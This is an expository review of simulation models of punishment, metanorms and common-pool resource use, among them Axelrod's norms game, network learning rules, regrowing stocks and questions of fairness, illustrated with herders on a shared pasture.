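Karin may be linked to Ida and still not see the cow. In their 2015 article, Mahmoud and colleagues let players metapunish only if they had seen the original defection, but kept a group in which everyone could potentially watch everyone else. The restriction is sensible because Karin can't reasonably blame Jonas for ignoring a cow she doesn't know about.

It also makes metapunishment much rarer. Jonas must see Ida's cow, Karin must see it too, and Karin must notice that Jonas did nothing. If these events are independent, *S*³ replaces *S*² in the formulas, and the average per opportunity to defect falls from *B*³/3 to *B*⁴/4. In a fully vengeful group of 20, vengefulness is then an advantage only when boldness is above about 0.14, rather than 0.014. This is about as damaging as Galan and Izquierdo's tenfold cut in the metapunishment payoffs, which left collapse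 as the only stable state.

The simulation results were consistent with this. In every run, the norm had lasted for a million rounds when players copied a random player with an above-average score, but it collapsed under the new restriction.

Mahmoud and colleagues then replaced copying with a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which players adjust their behaviour according to their own rewards and losses. Each player keeps three accounts, which start at zero every round:

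- The defection account gains 3 for each of the player's own defections and loses 9 for each punishment received for them.
- The punishment account loses 2 each time the player punishes or metapunishes somebody.
- The omission account loses 9 each time somebody metapunishes the player.

At the end of the round, only players with a below-average total score change their boldness and vengefulness. Such a player has a 1 percent chance of picking new values for both at random, and this random choice replaces mutation. Otherwise, it lowers its boldness by 1/7 if the defection account is negative and raises it by 1/7 if not. It lowers its vengefulness by 1/7 if punishing reduced its score more than failing to punish did, and raises it by 1/7 if not.

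Jonas no longer needs to know anyone else's strategy, but he does need to know the average score. If he lost 6 points this season by confronting neighbours and 18 by looking away, he will be a little readier to confront them next season. With this rule, the norm was in place in all runs, even after a million rounds and with metapunishment restricted to eyewitnesses. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the small steps, because one lenient player can no longer pass its whole strategy to many others before they notice that leniency loses them points.

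The way the rule handles ties may also help. A player who has neither punished anyone nor been metapunished has zero in both accounts, and if its total is below average, the rule makes it more vengeful. Suppose one player defects and nobody sees it. The defector gains 3 and each of the other 19 loses 1, so all 19 are below average and become more vengeful, although they have learned nothing about punishment. They also become bolder, because their defection accounts are not negative. In Axelrod's game, vengefulness could drift down when nobody was punishing, whereas this rule pushes it up. The result is therefore weaker evidence for learning in general than for this particular rule.

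### Rings and shortcuts

In *Establishing Norms with Metanorms over Interaction Topologies*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues tested the learning rule on networks, keeping Axelrod's payoffs. Players now compared themselves only with their neighbours, and a defection hurt only the defector's neighbours.

The simplest network was a ring, or one-dimensional lattice, of 51 players, each linked to the same number of neighbours on either side. Each setting was run ten times for a million rounds. With one neighbour on each side, players seldom defected but also seldom punished. Two on each side were enough to keep boldness close to zero. Vengefulness rose more slowly as neighbours were added and levelled off only at about 15 on each side, when each player could watch 30 of the other 50. In rings with three neighbours on each side, increasing the number of players from 51 to 1,001 made no difference.

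Next, they turned the rings into small-world networks by redirecting some links to random players. Boldness stayed very low, but the more links they redirected, the less vengeful the players became. Population size now also mattered. With five neighbours on each side, adding players had little effect when 20 percent of the links were random, but reduced vengefulness when 40 percent or more were.

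Mahmoud and colleagues explain this by saying that players with distant links have to help enforce the norm in several places at once. A simpler explanation is the number of triangles in the network. In a ring, the number of triangles around each player stays the same however many players join. Random links rarely form triangles, and do so even less often in a larger population. If a player has ten random acquaintances, the chance that any two of them know each other is about 20 percent in a group of 51, but only 1 percent in a group of 1,001.

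This explanation depends on who could metapunish. In their description of the model, a metapunisher must be able to observe both the defector and the bystander, as in Galán's game. But their printed algorithm checks only for a link to the bystander. If their program did the same, triangles had no special role, and their own explanation is more plausible.

### The trouble with hubs

The learning rule failed on scale-free networks. Mahmoud and colleagues generated 1,000 of them, each with 1,000 players. In each, five players were hubs and the rest typically had two to four links. After a million rounds, average boldness and vengefulness were still in the middle of the range in every run.

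Hubs soon stopped defecting, because many neighbours could punish them. But they also had many defectors to punish, which greatly lowered their scores, so they became less vengeful. Their neighbours then metapunished them, and they became more vengeful again. Outliers scored higher than the hubs they were linked to. Since only players who scored below their neighbours' average changed strategy, most of the population kept the strategies they had.

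Mahmoud and colleagues made three changes in turn:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Every player learns, whatever the others score | High boldness, low vengefulness: the norm collapses |
| Players also see everything their direct neighbours do | Low boldness, low vengefulness |
| The size of each adjustment depends on the size of the gain or loss | Low boldness, moderate vengefulness |

The first change made matters worse because outliers gained more from defecting than they lost to punishment. Under Axelrod's rule that visibility varies, an outlier with boldness *b* and two neighbours who each punish half the defections they see has an expected gain of 3*b* and an expected loss of 4.5*b*², so it gains overall if *b* is below two-thirds. If both neighbours see every defection, it gains 3 points from each one and loses 9 on average, which explains why boldness fell after the second change.

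The third change, called dynamic policy adaptation, keeps the maximum adjustment of 1/7 but multiplies it by the player's gain or loss as a fraction of the largest possible one. With four opportunities to defect and *k* neighbours, the largest possible loss from defecting is 4(9*k* − 3), or 60 for an outlier with two neighbours and 708 for a hub with 20. An outlier that lost 12 points by defecting lowers its boldness by a fifth of the maximum, or about 0.03. The rule for vengefulness works the same way. In the paper's example, an outlier could spend at most 176 points on punishing in a round. If it spent 6 and lost nothing for failing to punish, its vengefulness would fall by only 0.005, whereas the old rule would have lowered it by 0.14.

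Mahmoud and colleagues say that outliers now give up punishing slowly enough for metapunishment to keep them punishing. But the moderate vengefulness could instead come from the 1 percent of players who choose random traits in each round, since those traits average one half. When hardly anyone defects, players lose almost nothing by being vengeful, so nothing moves the average away from one half. That average is enough to deter outliers, because two neighbours who see everything need an average vengefulness of only 1/6 to make defection unprofitable. A run without metapunishment would have shown whether the metanorm made any difference.

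In *Norm Emergence*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues had earlier reported the same results from runs of only 1,000 rounds, so the outcomes don't seem to depend on very long runs. The final version also worked on samples of 1,000 nodes from three real networks: the file-sharing service Gnutella, the consumer review site Epinions, and email traffic at a European institution.

### Penalties that depend on the offender's record

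In the models so far, each punishment took the same number of points from every offender. In *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues made the penalty depend on the offender's past behaviour. They multiplied the number of defections the punisher remembered by the share of remembered dealings in which the offender had defected. Someone who defected in all of ten dealings would lose a hundred times as much as someone who defected in one of ten. Players remembered only the last 20 events, so older offences stopped counting.

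They tested this on a scale-free network of 1,000 players who could interact with any other player, however distant. If a player requested a file from another and didn't get it, only the requester could punish the other player. The players who relayed the request saw what happened and could metapunish the requester for not punishing.

In all 1,000 runs, players ended up both bold and vengeful. Metapunishment got victims to punish, but they usually knew little about the offender's record, so the penalties were too small to outweigh the temptation to defect.

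Mahmoud and colleagues then let the victim ask the players along the route about the offender and average their information with its own. Boldness dropped sharply and vengefulness stayed high. Averaging helps only if those players have seen more of the offender than the victim has, which is likely when the route passes through hubs. It also requires honest reports, which Mahmoud and colleagues assumed. On the pasture, Jonas would have to trust what Ida's neighbours told him about her, including any who had quarrelled with her.

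### Punishers with a limited budget

Axelrod's players can run up any enforcement cost, whereas a herder has only so many hours for patrolling and arguing. Mahmoud, Miles and Luck (2016), in *Cooperation Emergence under Resource-Constrained Peer Punishment*, gave each player a fixed budget for punishment and metapunishment, renewed every round. Each experiment had 1,000 players and 1,000 runs of a million rounds. They compared three methods:

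| Method | Ring, budget of 12 | Smallest budget that worked on a scale-free network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 9, at a cost of 2 | Works with up to 6 neighbours on each side | About 50 |
| Penalty based on the offender's record | Works only in small neighbourhoods | 10 |
| Penalty based on the offender's record and the punisher's budget | Works with 2 to 9 on each side, all the sizes tested | 4 |

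With fixed penalties, a budget of 6 was enough for three neighbours on each side and a budget of 8 for four. In all three cases, the norm needed about one unit of budget per neighbour. When players had more neighbours than their budget could cover, they became both bold and vengeful. They were willing to punish but had no budget left to do so.

Much of the budget went on excessive punishment. Suppose each player has 16 neighbours and a budget of 12, and everyone defects at every opportunity. The combined budget of 1,000 players is enough for 6,000 punishments per round. If all 16 neighbours punish each defection, the budget runs out after 375 of the round's 4,000 defections. Each of those 375 gains the defector 3 points and loses them 144, while the other 3,625 go unpunished.

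The third method divides a player's budget by the number of neighbours, then raises or lowers the penalty according to whether the offender has defected more or less than the neighbourhood average. In Mahmoud and colleagues' example, a player with five units and ten neighbours would take about 0.5 points from a typical defector. That alone would deter nobody, but ten neighbours together would take 5 points, more than the 3 a defector gains by defecting. Herders with little time would therefore do better to complain mildly to every offender than to ruin the first one they catch, provided enough of them complain.

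### Conditions for a lasting metanorm

Across these models, a metanorm seems most likely to last where people's neighbours know each other and violations are easy to see. It also helps if people change their habits gradually and can respond to every offender without losing too much. The results differ on how much each condition matters, mostly because the models use different rules.

Adding neighbours helps in Mahmoud's rings but hurts in Galán's analysis, which holds the number of triangles constant. In a ring, going from 10 neighbours to 20 raises the number of triangles around each player from 30 to 135, still above the roughly 117 required by the formula. Sobkowicz found that the kind of network hardly mattered, probably because his players could metapunish a neighbour merely for being unwilling to punish. They did not need to know any particular defector, so triangles made no difference.

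It is also unclear whether players need metanorms at all. In a 2015 simulation without metapunishment, 1,000 players on random and small-world networks, each with about 100 neighbours, mostly stopped defecting. They copied neighbours with high scores, but scores added up over a player's life, so an early advantage could keep a strategy popular long after it had stopped working. When scores reset every four rounds, as in Axelrod's game, the norm collapsed again where violations were hard to see.

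The studies also define success differently. Mahmoud and colleagues count low boldness with moderate vengefulness as an established norm on scale-free networks, but Galán and colleagues require an average vengefulness of at least 6/7.

For a shared pasture, the largest difference between Galán's model and Mahmoud's is who suffers from a violation. In Galán's model all players do, whereas in Mahmoud's networks only the defector's neighbours lose a point each, so an outlier with two neighbours gains 3 points by defecting while the others lose 2 in total. If everyone defected once, that outlier would end at +1 and a hub with 100 neighbours at −97. Restraint on such a network benefits hubs and leaves outliers like this one worse off.

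In the final version of the scale-free model, players would learn to obey and enforce the norm just as readily if defection hurt nobody. Each player now learns from its own three accounts, so the points it loses to other players' defections no longer affect its decisions.

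## Punishment in models of a resource that regrows

Axelrod's game has fixed payoffs and does not model the pasture itself, so an extra cow hurts the other herders only in the round when its owner adds it. On a real pasture, what cattle eat this year affects how much grass grows next year. Modellers represent this with a stock, a quantity that grows by itself and shrinks as people harvest it.

### What a stock changes

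Ghorbani and Bravo use a standard rule for growth, the logistic equation. If *R* is the stock, *K* the most that the land can carry and *r* the growth rate, then in each round the stock grows by

Δ*R* = *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*).

Grass grows slowly when there is little left to spread or when the pasture is nearly full, and fastest when the pasture is at half of capacity.

Suppose the pasture can carry 1,000 units of grass and *r* is 0.4. At a stock of 500, 100 units regrow each round, so 20 herders can take 5 each per round indefinitely. If they take 10 each, the pasture is bare in the fifth round.

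| End of round | All take 5 | One takes 10, the rest 5 | All take 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 500 | 495 | 400 |
| 2 | 500 | 490 | 296 |
| 3 | 500 | 485 | 179 |
| 4 | 500 | 480 | 38 |
| 5 | 500 | 475 | 0 |
| 20 | 500 | 366 | 0 |
| 32 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy herders end with about 43 units each, which the restrained herders pass in the ninth round. If the greedy herders had stopped when 38 units of grass were left, the grass would have needed about nine rounds without grazing to return to 500.

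When only one herder takes 10 units, the harm is delayed. He gains 5 extra units in the first round, and nobody else loses anything. The others can keep taking their 5 units for 31 rounds before the grass runs out. Players who copy whoever did best in the last few rounds would copy him long before they noticed any damage.

The harm also depends on how much grass is left. At a stock of 200, each further unit taken reduces the next round's growth by about 0.24 units. At 800, taking a unit increases growth by the same amount, because the grass is crowded.

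Finally, the temptation to overharvest changes with the size of the stock. When grass or fish are scarce, an extra hour of harvesting brings in less, so people gain less by breaking the limit. If restraint lets the stock recover, the temptation grows again.

### Defectors, cooperators and enforcers

*The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use* (Sethi and Somanathan, 1996) combines costly punishment with a stock that regrows. Each of *n* users chooses either a low harvesting effort *L* or a high effort *H*. Each unit of effort costs *w* and brings in an average harvest worth *A*, which increases with the stock and decreases with total effort.

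Cooperators choose low effort and punish nobody. Defectors choose high effort. Enforcers choose low effort and punish every defector, at a cost of γ to themselves and δ to the defector. If *d* is the share of defectors and *e* the share of enforcers, the payoffs are:

- cooperator: *L*(*A* − *w*)
- defector: *H*(*A* − *w*) − δ*ne*
- enforcer: *L*(*A* − *w*) − γ*nd*

Each strategy spreads or shrinks in proportion to how far its payoff lies above or below the average.

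Nobody punishes the cooperators for leaving enforcement to others. Sethi and Somanathan knew of the theory in which players punish non-punishers, then anyone who fails to punish the non-punishers, and so on, but found little support for it in fieldwork. Some case studies suggested that such punishment was unlikely, and others explicitly ruled it out.

Enforcers do worse than cooperators as long as there is anyone to punish, so we might expect them to die out as they did in the norms game. But they lose less and less as defectors become rare. If there are enough enforcers at the start, the defectors disappear first, and after that enforcers and cooperators do equally well. A population without defectors can resist a small group of them if the share of enforcers is greater than

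(*H* − *L*)(*A* − *w*) / (δ*n*).

The numerator is what a user gains by defecting, and the denominator is what a defector would lose if everyone else were an enforcer. The enforcement cost γ does not appear, because enforcers lose almost nothing by punishing when defectors are few, but it does affect how large a group of defectors the population can absorb. A population of defectors is always stable too, since a few enforcers cannot do them much harm.

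The SES Library, an online collection of models at Arizona State University, includes a version with eight users and a capacity of 100. (Its text lists a growth rate of 0.2 and its code 0.7, but only 0.7 fits the results it describes.) In this version, restraint cannot be stable if the penalty δ is below about 1.9. Restraint requires about 93 percent of users to be enforcers when the penalty is 2, and about 27 percent when it is 7. If restraint wins, the stock settles at about 44 and each user earns about 19. If defectors win, the stock settles at about 32 and each user earns less than 4. Earnings fall far more than the stock does because users spend more effort competing for the same harvest.

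Sethi and Somanathan thought that their result explained Axelrod's simulations of the norms game, in which a norm sometimes took hold. Galan and Izquierdo later found that the norm in those simulations almost always collapses eventually. The two findings are compatible because restraint is only weakly stable in Sethi and Somanathan's model. After a few defectors appear and die out, the share of enforcers is slightly lower and does not recover. If defectors keep appearing, that share can eventually fall below the threshold. Sethi and Somanathan showed in numerical examples that restraint can survive if new enforcers also keep appearing, but only for some payoff values.

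### How a grazing norm can break down suddenly

More enforcers are needed to sustain restraint if the harvest becomes more valuable or if punishment hurts less. A new road can cause both changes, by giving herders a market for their animals and a life outside the village, where their neighbours' disapproval doesn't matter. For a while nothing seems to change, because there are still enough enforcers. Once there are too few, defectors spread quickly and the stock falls. Restraint doesn't recover even if prices later return to their old level, because a population of defectors is stable at any price.

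Whether the resource survives depends partly on when people stop harvesting. Many animal populations have a minimum viable stock, below which they decline even without harvesting, though the logistic equation has no such minimum. The resource survives in a depleted state if harvesting stops being worthwhile before the stock falls that low. If harvesting is still worthwhile below the minimum, the loss of the norm can lead to extinction, unless extra effort adds so little to the harvest that the stock levels off above the minimum.

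Sethi and Somanathan illustrate the breakdown with the forests of Kumaun in northern India. Before the British conquest in 1815, nearly every forest belonged to a village, and village norms limited its use. Between 1911 and 1917, the colonial government took over large areas to manage the timber for railway construction. Villagers protested and set huge fires. In 1925 the government gave way and opened the less valuable oak forests to "all bona fide residents of Kumaun", which also removed the old village boundaries. The law now protected people who broke the customary limits. Over the next five years, deforestation was faster than ever before, and in 1931 the conservator of forests wrote that the oak was "melting away".

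The case fits the model, but ownership, law and access all changed within 15 years, so it cannot show how much of the damage came from weaker sanctions. It does count against the idea that villagers would resume their old restraint once the government withdrew.

Some villages in Kumaun also paid watchmen from a voluntary fund. Sethi and Somanathan sketch a version of their model in which enforcers punish people who don't contribute, much as in the prepaid punishment fund that Sigmund and colleagues studied. This version is the closest they come to a metanorm, since someone who doesn't contribute has failed to support enforcement. But a contributor who doesn't punish non-contributors still goes unpunished.

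### Scarcity and variable rainfall

*Robustness of norm-driven cooperation in the commons to environmental variability* (Schlüter, Tavoni and Levin, 2014; journal article on the model, 2016) models farmers who share a groundwater reservoir. Norm followers pump the amount that is best for the group, and violators pump up to almost four times as much. *CPNorm* (Meyer, 2017), a re-implementation of the model, describes a farmer's payoff as a share of total production, in proportion to pumping, minus the cost of extraction.

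Norm followers shun violators, for instance by refusing to lend them machinery or give them access to a market stall. A violator loses more when there are more norm followers and when the violator earned much more than the norm followers did. Farmers then meet in random pairs, and the less successful farmer in each pair may copy the other.

Every norm follower takes part in the shunning and loses a fixed amount of payoff by doing so, however many violators there are. The model therefore has no second-order free riders to punish under a metanorm. Yamagishi and Takahashi assumed the same link between following a rule and enforcing it.

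If enough farmers follow the norm at the start, mild violators die out. Where violators take much more, a minority of them survive alongside the norm followers, who make up about 70 percent of farmers. When Schlüter and colleagues lowered the maximum penalty from 0.34 to about 0.33, this mixture disappeared over a wide range of serious violations, and everyone became a violator.

They then varied the water supply. Raising the average inflow above its normal level of 50 units made cooperation collapse, because violators earned more from the extra water than they lost by being shunned. When water was scarce, with an inflow of 20 or less, about 60 percent of farmers followed the norm in the long run, even if very few had done so at the start.

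Year-to-year changes in the water supply could either weaken or support cooperation. With small fluctuations, a wet year gave violators an advantage, and some norm followers copied them. That weakened the shunning, so another wet year could be enough to end cooperation. With large fluctuations, violators' gains in wet years did not make up for their losses in dry ones. They were shunned as severely as before but earned less on average, and the norm survived more often.

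Both encouraging results require shunning to hurt just as much when water is short. That is doubtful for some of the sanctions in the model, because a farmer with no crop loses little by being denied a market stall. Schlüter and colleagues report from their fieldwork in Uzbekistan that people who were unsure of their future water supply took as much as they could as insurance. The farmers in their model don't look ahead, so they can't do this, and the model probably overstates how much scarcity and uncertainty favour restraint.

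### Heavier sanctions can backfire

In both of these models, a heavier penalty only helps the norm. Mankat (2024), in *Norms as a Solution to the Tragedy of the Commons*, let people's beliefs change as well as their behaviour and found a more mixed effect. Heavier penalties give people more reason to hold back, but they can also lead to a pattern of behaviour in which the norm loses support.

In Mankat's model, some people believe that overusing the resource is wrong and feel guilty if they do it. Everyone who overuses it faces disapproval, which is stronger if more people hold the belief and more people hold back. Believers hold back if guilt and disapproval together outweigh the material payoff they give up. Other people hold back only if disapproval alone outweighs it.

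Beliefs spread from people who are socially successful. Social success depends on people's material gains and the disapproval they face, but not on their guilt. Institutions such as schools can also promote the norm. Behaviour adjusts almost at once, while beliefs and the resource stock change slowly.

Suppose that a herder loses 5 points by holding back, that a believer who overgrazes loses 3 points to guilt, and that anyone who overgrazes loses 1 point to disapproval. Everyone then overgrazes, and believers are as successful as their neighbours. If disapproval rises to 3, believers would lose 6 points by overgrazing, so they hold back, while the others lose only 3 and keep overgrazing. The pasture improves immediately. But believers now give up 5 points to avoid losing 3, so if material losses and disapproval count equally, they are 2 points less successful than the people who overgraze.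 Fewer people adopt their belief, disapproval weakens, and in time the believers overgraze too.

Strong enough support from schools or other institutions could prevent this. So could disapproval above 5 points, because then everyone would hold back. The danger comes from sanctions that restrain people who already believe in the norm but are too light to restrain anyone else.

Mankat also shows that a shared belief may not be enough to protect the stock consistently. People give up more by holding back when the resource is plentiful, so even a society of believers can alternate between periods when everyone overuses it and periods when nobody does. People in this model lose nothing by expressing disapproval and face no penalty for keeping quiet.

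### Limits that users choose for themselves

In the models described so far, the modeller sets the limit, but in Ghorbani and Bravo's model 100 users choose it. Each user has a habit, such as taking 10 units every second round. The users meet regularly, and if enough of them have run short, the most common habit becomes a rule for everyone. All users then obey the rule, so there are no violators or non-punishers to punish. Ghorbani and Bravo left cheating and sanctions to later versions.

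In half of the 324,000 simulations, users could not make rules. When they could, the final stock was on average about 3,500 units higher, in a resource with a capacity of 5,000 to 20,000, and users were slightly better off. Users and the resource both did worse if meetings were rare or if more users had to be dissatisfied before a rule could change, which supports Ostrom's principle that users should have a say in changing the rules.

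A rule can be too generous even if everyone obeys it. In the poorest setting, with a capacity of 5,000 and a growth rate of 0.1, at most 125 units regrow per round. The most common rule there allowed each user 12 units every second round, or an average of 600 per round for the whole group. Users could not have taken that much for long, although Ghorbani and Bravo report that the stock in this setting was still higher on average with a rule than without one.

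### Limits that evolve through punishment

In *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2023) let punishment determine the limit on how much agents eat. Each agent has three traits between 0 and 1: a bite size (how much it eats per round), a sanction threshold (how much it lets others eat) and a sanction strength. In each round, an agent checks how much the ten agents before it ate. It takes energy from any that ate more than its threshold and loses a tenth of that amount itself. Agents with enough energy reproduce, and those that run out die.

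In most runs without noise, the agents punished each other heavily at first and then settled on a shared bite size. This size differed from run to run, so it was a convention rather than the only workable amount.

When the traits varied randomly each time an agent used them, punishment never died down. A moderate agent could still lose energy to a neighbour who happened to be strict at the time. These populations typically had about 20 members, while those without this random variation grew to thousands on the same supply of food.

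An error in the program had set every mutated trait to 1. After Anagnou and colleagues corrected it, noisy populations were still smaller and punished more, but no longer had larger bite sizes. The corrected runs were also longer, and they showed that average bite size slowly rose, because agents that ate slightly more could reproduce faster and each increase was too small to attract much punishment. Axelrod's players either defect or don't, so his norm cannot erode in this way.

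Anagnou and colleagues added mood to a similar model in *Normative Feeling* (2025). Without punishment, bite size rose to the maximum in practically every run, and populations grew while food was plentiful and then crashed. With punishment, agents evolved to eat less after losing energy, which often happened because another agent had punished them. Some of these populations avoided the crashes. But different runs settled on bite sizes across the whole range, including very large ones, so punishment could maintain greed as well as restraint.

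In both models, agents punish overeating but never punish each other for failing to punish it. They can go hungry, but they can't damage the source of their food, because the supply doesn't depend on what they leave behind. In the 2023 model, 100 units arrive every round even if the agents have eaten everything, and the 100 agents at the start could all take the largest possible bite without the food running out.

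### Metanorms and a living resource

Models that combine metanorms with a stock that regrows appear to be rare. *Modeling social norms in social-ecological systems* (Prawitz, Schwarz and Donges, 2026) reviews 153 models in which norms influence how people treat their environment, 106 of them about common-pool resources. In some, violators lose a fixed amount or an amount that depends on how many punishers there are. In others, users lose more the further their harvest exceeds the average. Prawitz and colleagues describe no model in which people punish others for ignoring a violation, but they did not look for metanorms specifically, so some of the 153 models may include them.

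Bechthold, Barfuss and colleagues (2025) model norms in more detail in *Social norms and groups structure safe operating spaces in renewable resource use*, distinguishing what people see others do from what they think others approve of. The resource grows logistically, but each agent harvests a private stock, and the paper leaves shared stocks and sanctions to later work.

Some findings from Axelrod's game should still apply to a pasture that regrows. For instance, Jonas's reasons for confronting Ida don't depend directly on how much grass there is.

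The effect of rising temptation as the stock recovers is harder to predict. In Sethi and Somanathan's model, a more valuable harvest makes restraint less secure. Galan and Izquierdo found the reverse in the metanorms game, where a stronger temptation made the norm last longer. A recovering pasture could therefore weaken or strengthen a metanorm, and only a model with both a regrowing resource and metanorms could show which effect is larger.

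A more serious problem is that the stock can shrink too far before a metanorm takes effect. Axelrod's players start with an average boldness of about one half and keep their strategies for four rounds. If herders take 5 units when they obey the limit and 10 when they don't, the group takes about 150 units per round. After four rounds, the stock has fallen from 500 to 285, and only 82 units regrow in the next round. Even if a metanorm then made everyone obey the limit, the group would take 100 units per round and the grass would run out eight rounds later. To save the pasture, the herders would have to lower the limit to about 4 units each and start punishing neighbours who still took 5.

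## Whether metanorms make norms fair

Suppose the herders save the pasture by cutting the limit to 4 units of grass per family, or 80 in all. They could also have allowed ten families 7 units each and the other ten 1 unit each. The total is the same, so the grass would recover just as well, and a metanorm could require everyone to enforce either rule.

### Three meanings of fairness

Fairness on the pasture can be judged by how the grass is shared. A common measure of inequality is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. It is 0 under the equal limit and 0.375 under the limit that favours ten families. Another measure is the share of whoever has least, which is 4 units under the equal limit and 1 under the other. The philosopher John Rawls defended a principle of this kind, maximin, which ranks arrangements by how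 well the worst-off person does.

Fairness can also apply to how the work of enforcement is divided. Everyone might do the same amount, or people might contribute in proportion to what they get from the pasture, as Ostrom's second principle suggests. With proportional contributions, a family with 7 units under the unequal limit would do seven times as much confronting as a family with 1.

Finally, sanctions are fair if they fall only on people who broke the rule, and if people who did the same thing receive the same penalty. A village can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, for instance by dividing the grass equally but leaving all the enforcement to one family.

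### The case for metanorms

Metanorms improve fairness most by sharing out the work of enforcement. In a group of 20 herders where one always adds a cow and only one other punishes him, the punisher averages −2 points per added cow without a metanorm, while the 18 bystanders average −1. If a metanorm gets all 19 to punish, each averages −2, and none of them does better by leaving the punishing to others.

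This equality increases total losses. The 19 punishers together lose 19 points to enforcement instead of 1, and the defector loses 85.5 points on average instead of 4.5. Real herders could share the work with smaller losses by taking turns, but Axelrod's players have no way to arrange that.

Shares are also equal in Axelrod's game once the norm is in place, because Axelrod built that equality into the game. All players have the same opportunities and face the same penalties from the same number of neighbours, so the same level of boldness scores best for everyone. On networks with hubs, where players have different numbers of neighbours, the same rule left some players better off and others worse off.

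The results for sanctions are less encouraging. A herder who kept to the limit but ignored someone else's extra cow loses 9 points for each metapunishment, as much as the cow's owner loses for each punishment. In a random first generation, more than four-fifths of punishments are for looking away. Villagers who had agreed to confront offenders might accept that bystanders are punished, since a bystander would be breaking a promise. They would find the amounts harder to defend, because each neighbour loses 1 point to Ida's cow and Jonas can lose up to 162 for ignoring it.

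In the game, the same act can also bring different penalties, with or without metanorms, because the penalty depends on who happens to see it. If everyone is fully vengeful and each neighbour has a 10 percent chance of seeing a cow, the owner loses 17 points on average, but about one owner in seven loses nothing.

### A rule that benefits nobody

Metanorms may also enforce the wrong rule. Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour if it extends to people who fail to punish.

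In this kind of model, groups of *n* people form at random from a very large population. Each person first decides whether to contribute to a public good. A contributor gives up *c* to produce a benefit *b*, which the whole group shares equally, so the contributor gets *b*/*n* back. Everyone can then punish anyone else, giving up *k* to make that person lose *p*. The group stays together for another round with a fixed probability, and strategies that earn more spread through the population.

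Take a group in which everyone contributes and punishes anyone who does not. Someone who stops contributing saves *c* − *b*/*n* per round and loses *p* to each of the others. Contributing is therefore stable if

(*n* − 1)*p* > *c* − *b*/*n*.

The condition includes only the contributor's own small share of the benefit, not what the other members gain, so it can hold even if *b* is zero. With 20 people and Axelrod's penalty of 9, the left side is 171, so the group could uphold a rule that takes 170 points from every member each round and helps nobody, as long as everyone sees and punishes every violation.

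If people punish only violators, their reason for punishing has to be that they gain from the good behaviour that follows. In Henrich and Boyd's (2001) summary of this part of the result, punishment can then spread at first but never exceeds a modest frequency, because second-order free riders exploit the punishers. If people also punish bystanders, a bystander saves *k* by not punishing but can lose *p* to each of the others. With Axelrod's numbers, a bystander saves 2 points and can lose up to 162. Punishing is then the better choice whether or not the rule benefits the punisher.

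Metanorms therefore remove a check on bad rules. Without them, people enforce a rule only if they gain more from it than they lose by enforcing it. That check is weak, since ten favoured families would still enforce a limit on everyone else, but it prevents rules that leave all the enforcers worse off.

Benefits matter more when a norm is getting started. Noblit and Hadfield (2023) explain in *Normative Conflict and Normative Change* that punishers cannot invade a population of defectors who ignore punishment. Punishers need defectors who cooperate after being punished. When there are a few punishers, these defectors do better than those who ignore punishment. Once such defectors are common, punishers can spread by benefiting from their cooperation.

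On the pasture, a lone punisher among 19 defectors who give in would lose 38 points confronting them all in the first season. If each then stopped adding a cow, she would lose 19 fewer points in every later season and be ahead after three of them. If the rule were useless, she would never recover the 38 points. But Noblit and Hadfield point out that changes in the environment can turn a helpful norm into a harmful one, and they imagine a practice that every member of a group enforces even though it harms them all.

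The herders might have such a rule if a cattle disease once led them to burn a third of their hay every autumn. The disease is long gone, each family loses 50 points by burning the hay, and all 20 families hate doing it. But a family that refuses can lose 171 points, and a neighbour who lets it refuse can lose 162, so every family burns its hay and checks that its neighbours do too.

Real herders could hold a meeting, but the model has no stage for one. If all 20 families hate the rule and learn at the meeting that the others do too, they can agree to drop it that evening. This works only if people can speak up safely, which the man in the crowd in Axelrod's Texas example could not.

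### A limit that favours ten families

An unfair rule that benefits some people is probably a more common problem than a rule everyone hates. Under the unequal limit, Ida and Jonas might both belong to families allowed 1 unit each, and Jonas sees Ida take 2. If everyone is fully vengeful and each of the 18 others has an even chance of noticing him ignore it, he can expect to lose 81 points by ignoring it and 2 by confronting her. The numbers would be the same under the equal limit if Ida took 5 units instead of the 4 she was allowed. Jonas's choice depends on how likely his neighbours are to notice and punish his silence, not on the size of Ida's allowance.

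Nor does he have any reason to confront a family that takes 7 units, because the rule allows it.

The favoured families can also get the others to enforce the limit. Suppose the ten favoured families punish every violation and every bystander they notice, while one of the ten poorer families always breaks the limit and the other nine do nothing. Four punishers are enough to make enforcement the best strategy in a group of 20, so not all the favoured families would need to take part. If the bystanders copy whoever is doing better, they will learn to enforce the limit that keeps them poor.

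It is unclear whether unfair shares would weaken or strengthen the norm in a model like Axelrod's. An extra unit of grass is surely worth more to a family with 1 unit than to one with 4, so the poorer families have a stronger temptation to break the unequal limit. But in Galan and Izquierdo's simulations, a stronger temptation made the metanorm last longer. Real people might refuse to enforce a rule they resent as unjust, which Axelrod's players cannot do.

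### Strong herders and weak herders

Unequal outcomes can arise even when the rule is the same for everyone. In 1986 Axelrod simulated a strong group of 20 players and a weak group of 10. A defection hurt only members of the other group, and only they could punish it. A strong player lost 3 points when punished, and a weak player lost 9. Metapunishment took place within each group, so other strong players could punish a strong player who ignored a weak player's defection. Players copied only members of their own group.

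Without metanorms, both groups ended up bold and lenient, since even strong players preferred to leave enforcement to others. With metanorms, the strong group could restrain the weak group more easily than the weak group could restrain the strong one.

The difference comes from the payoffs. A strong herder who adds a cow at every opportunity gains 3 points each time and loses an average of 1.5 to each weak herder who punishes every violation he sees. Two such punishers cancel the gain, so deterring him takes at least three of the ten weak herders. One strong punisher is enough to deter a weak herder, who would lose 4.5 points.

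Even if everyone were fully vengeful, the groups would remain unequal. A strong herder with boldness *b* would expect to earn 3*b* − 15*b*² from each opportunity to add a cow, and a weak herder 3*b* − 90*b*². The best boldness would be 0.1 for the strong and about 0.017 for the weak, so strong herders would add a cow once in 10 opportunities and weak herders once in 60. Since there are also twice as many strong herders, each weak herder would lose 2 points per round to the other group's cows, while each strong herder would lose about 0.17.

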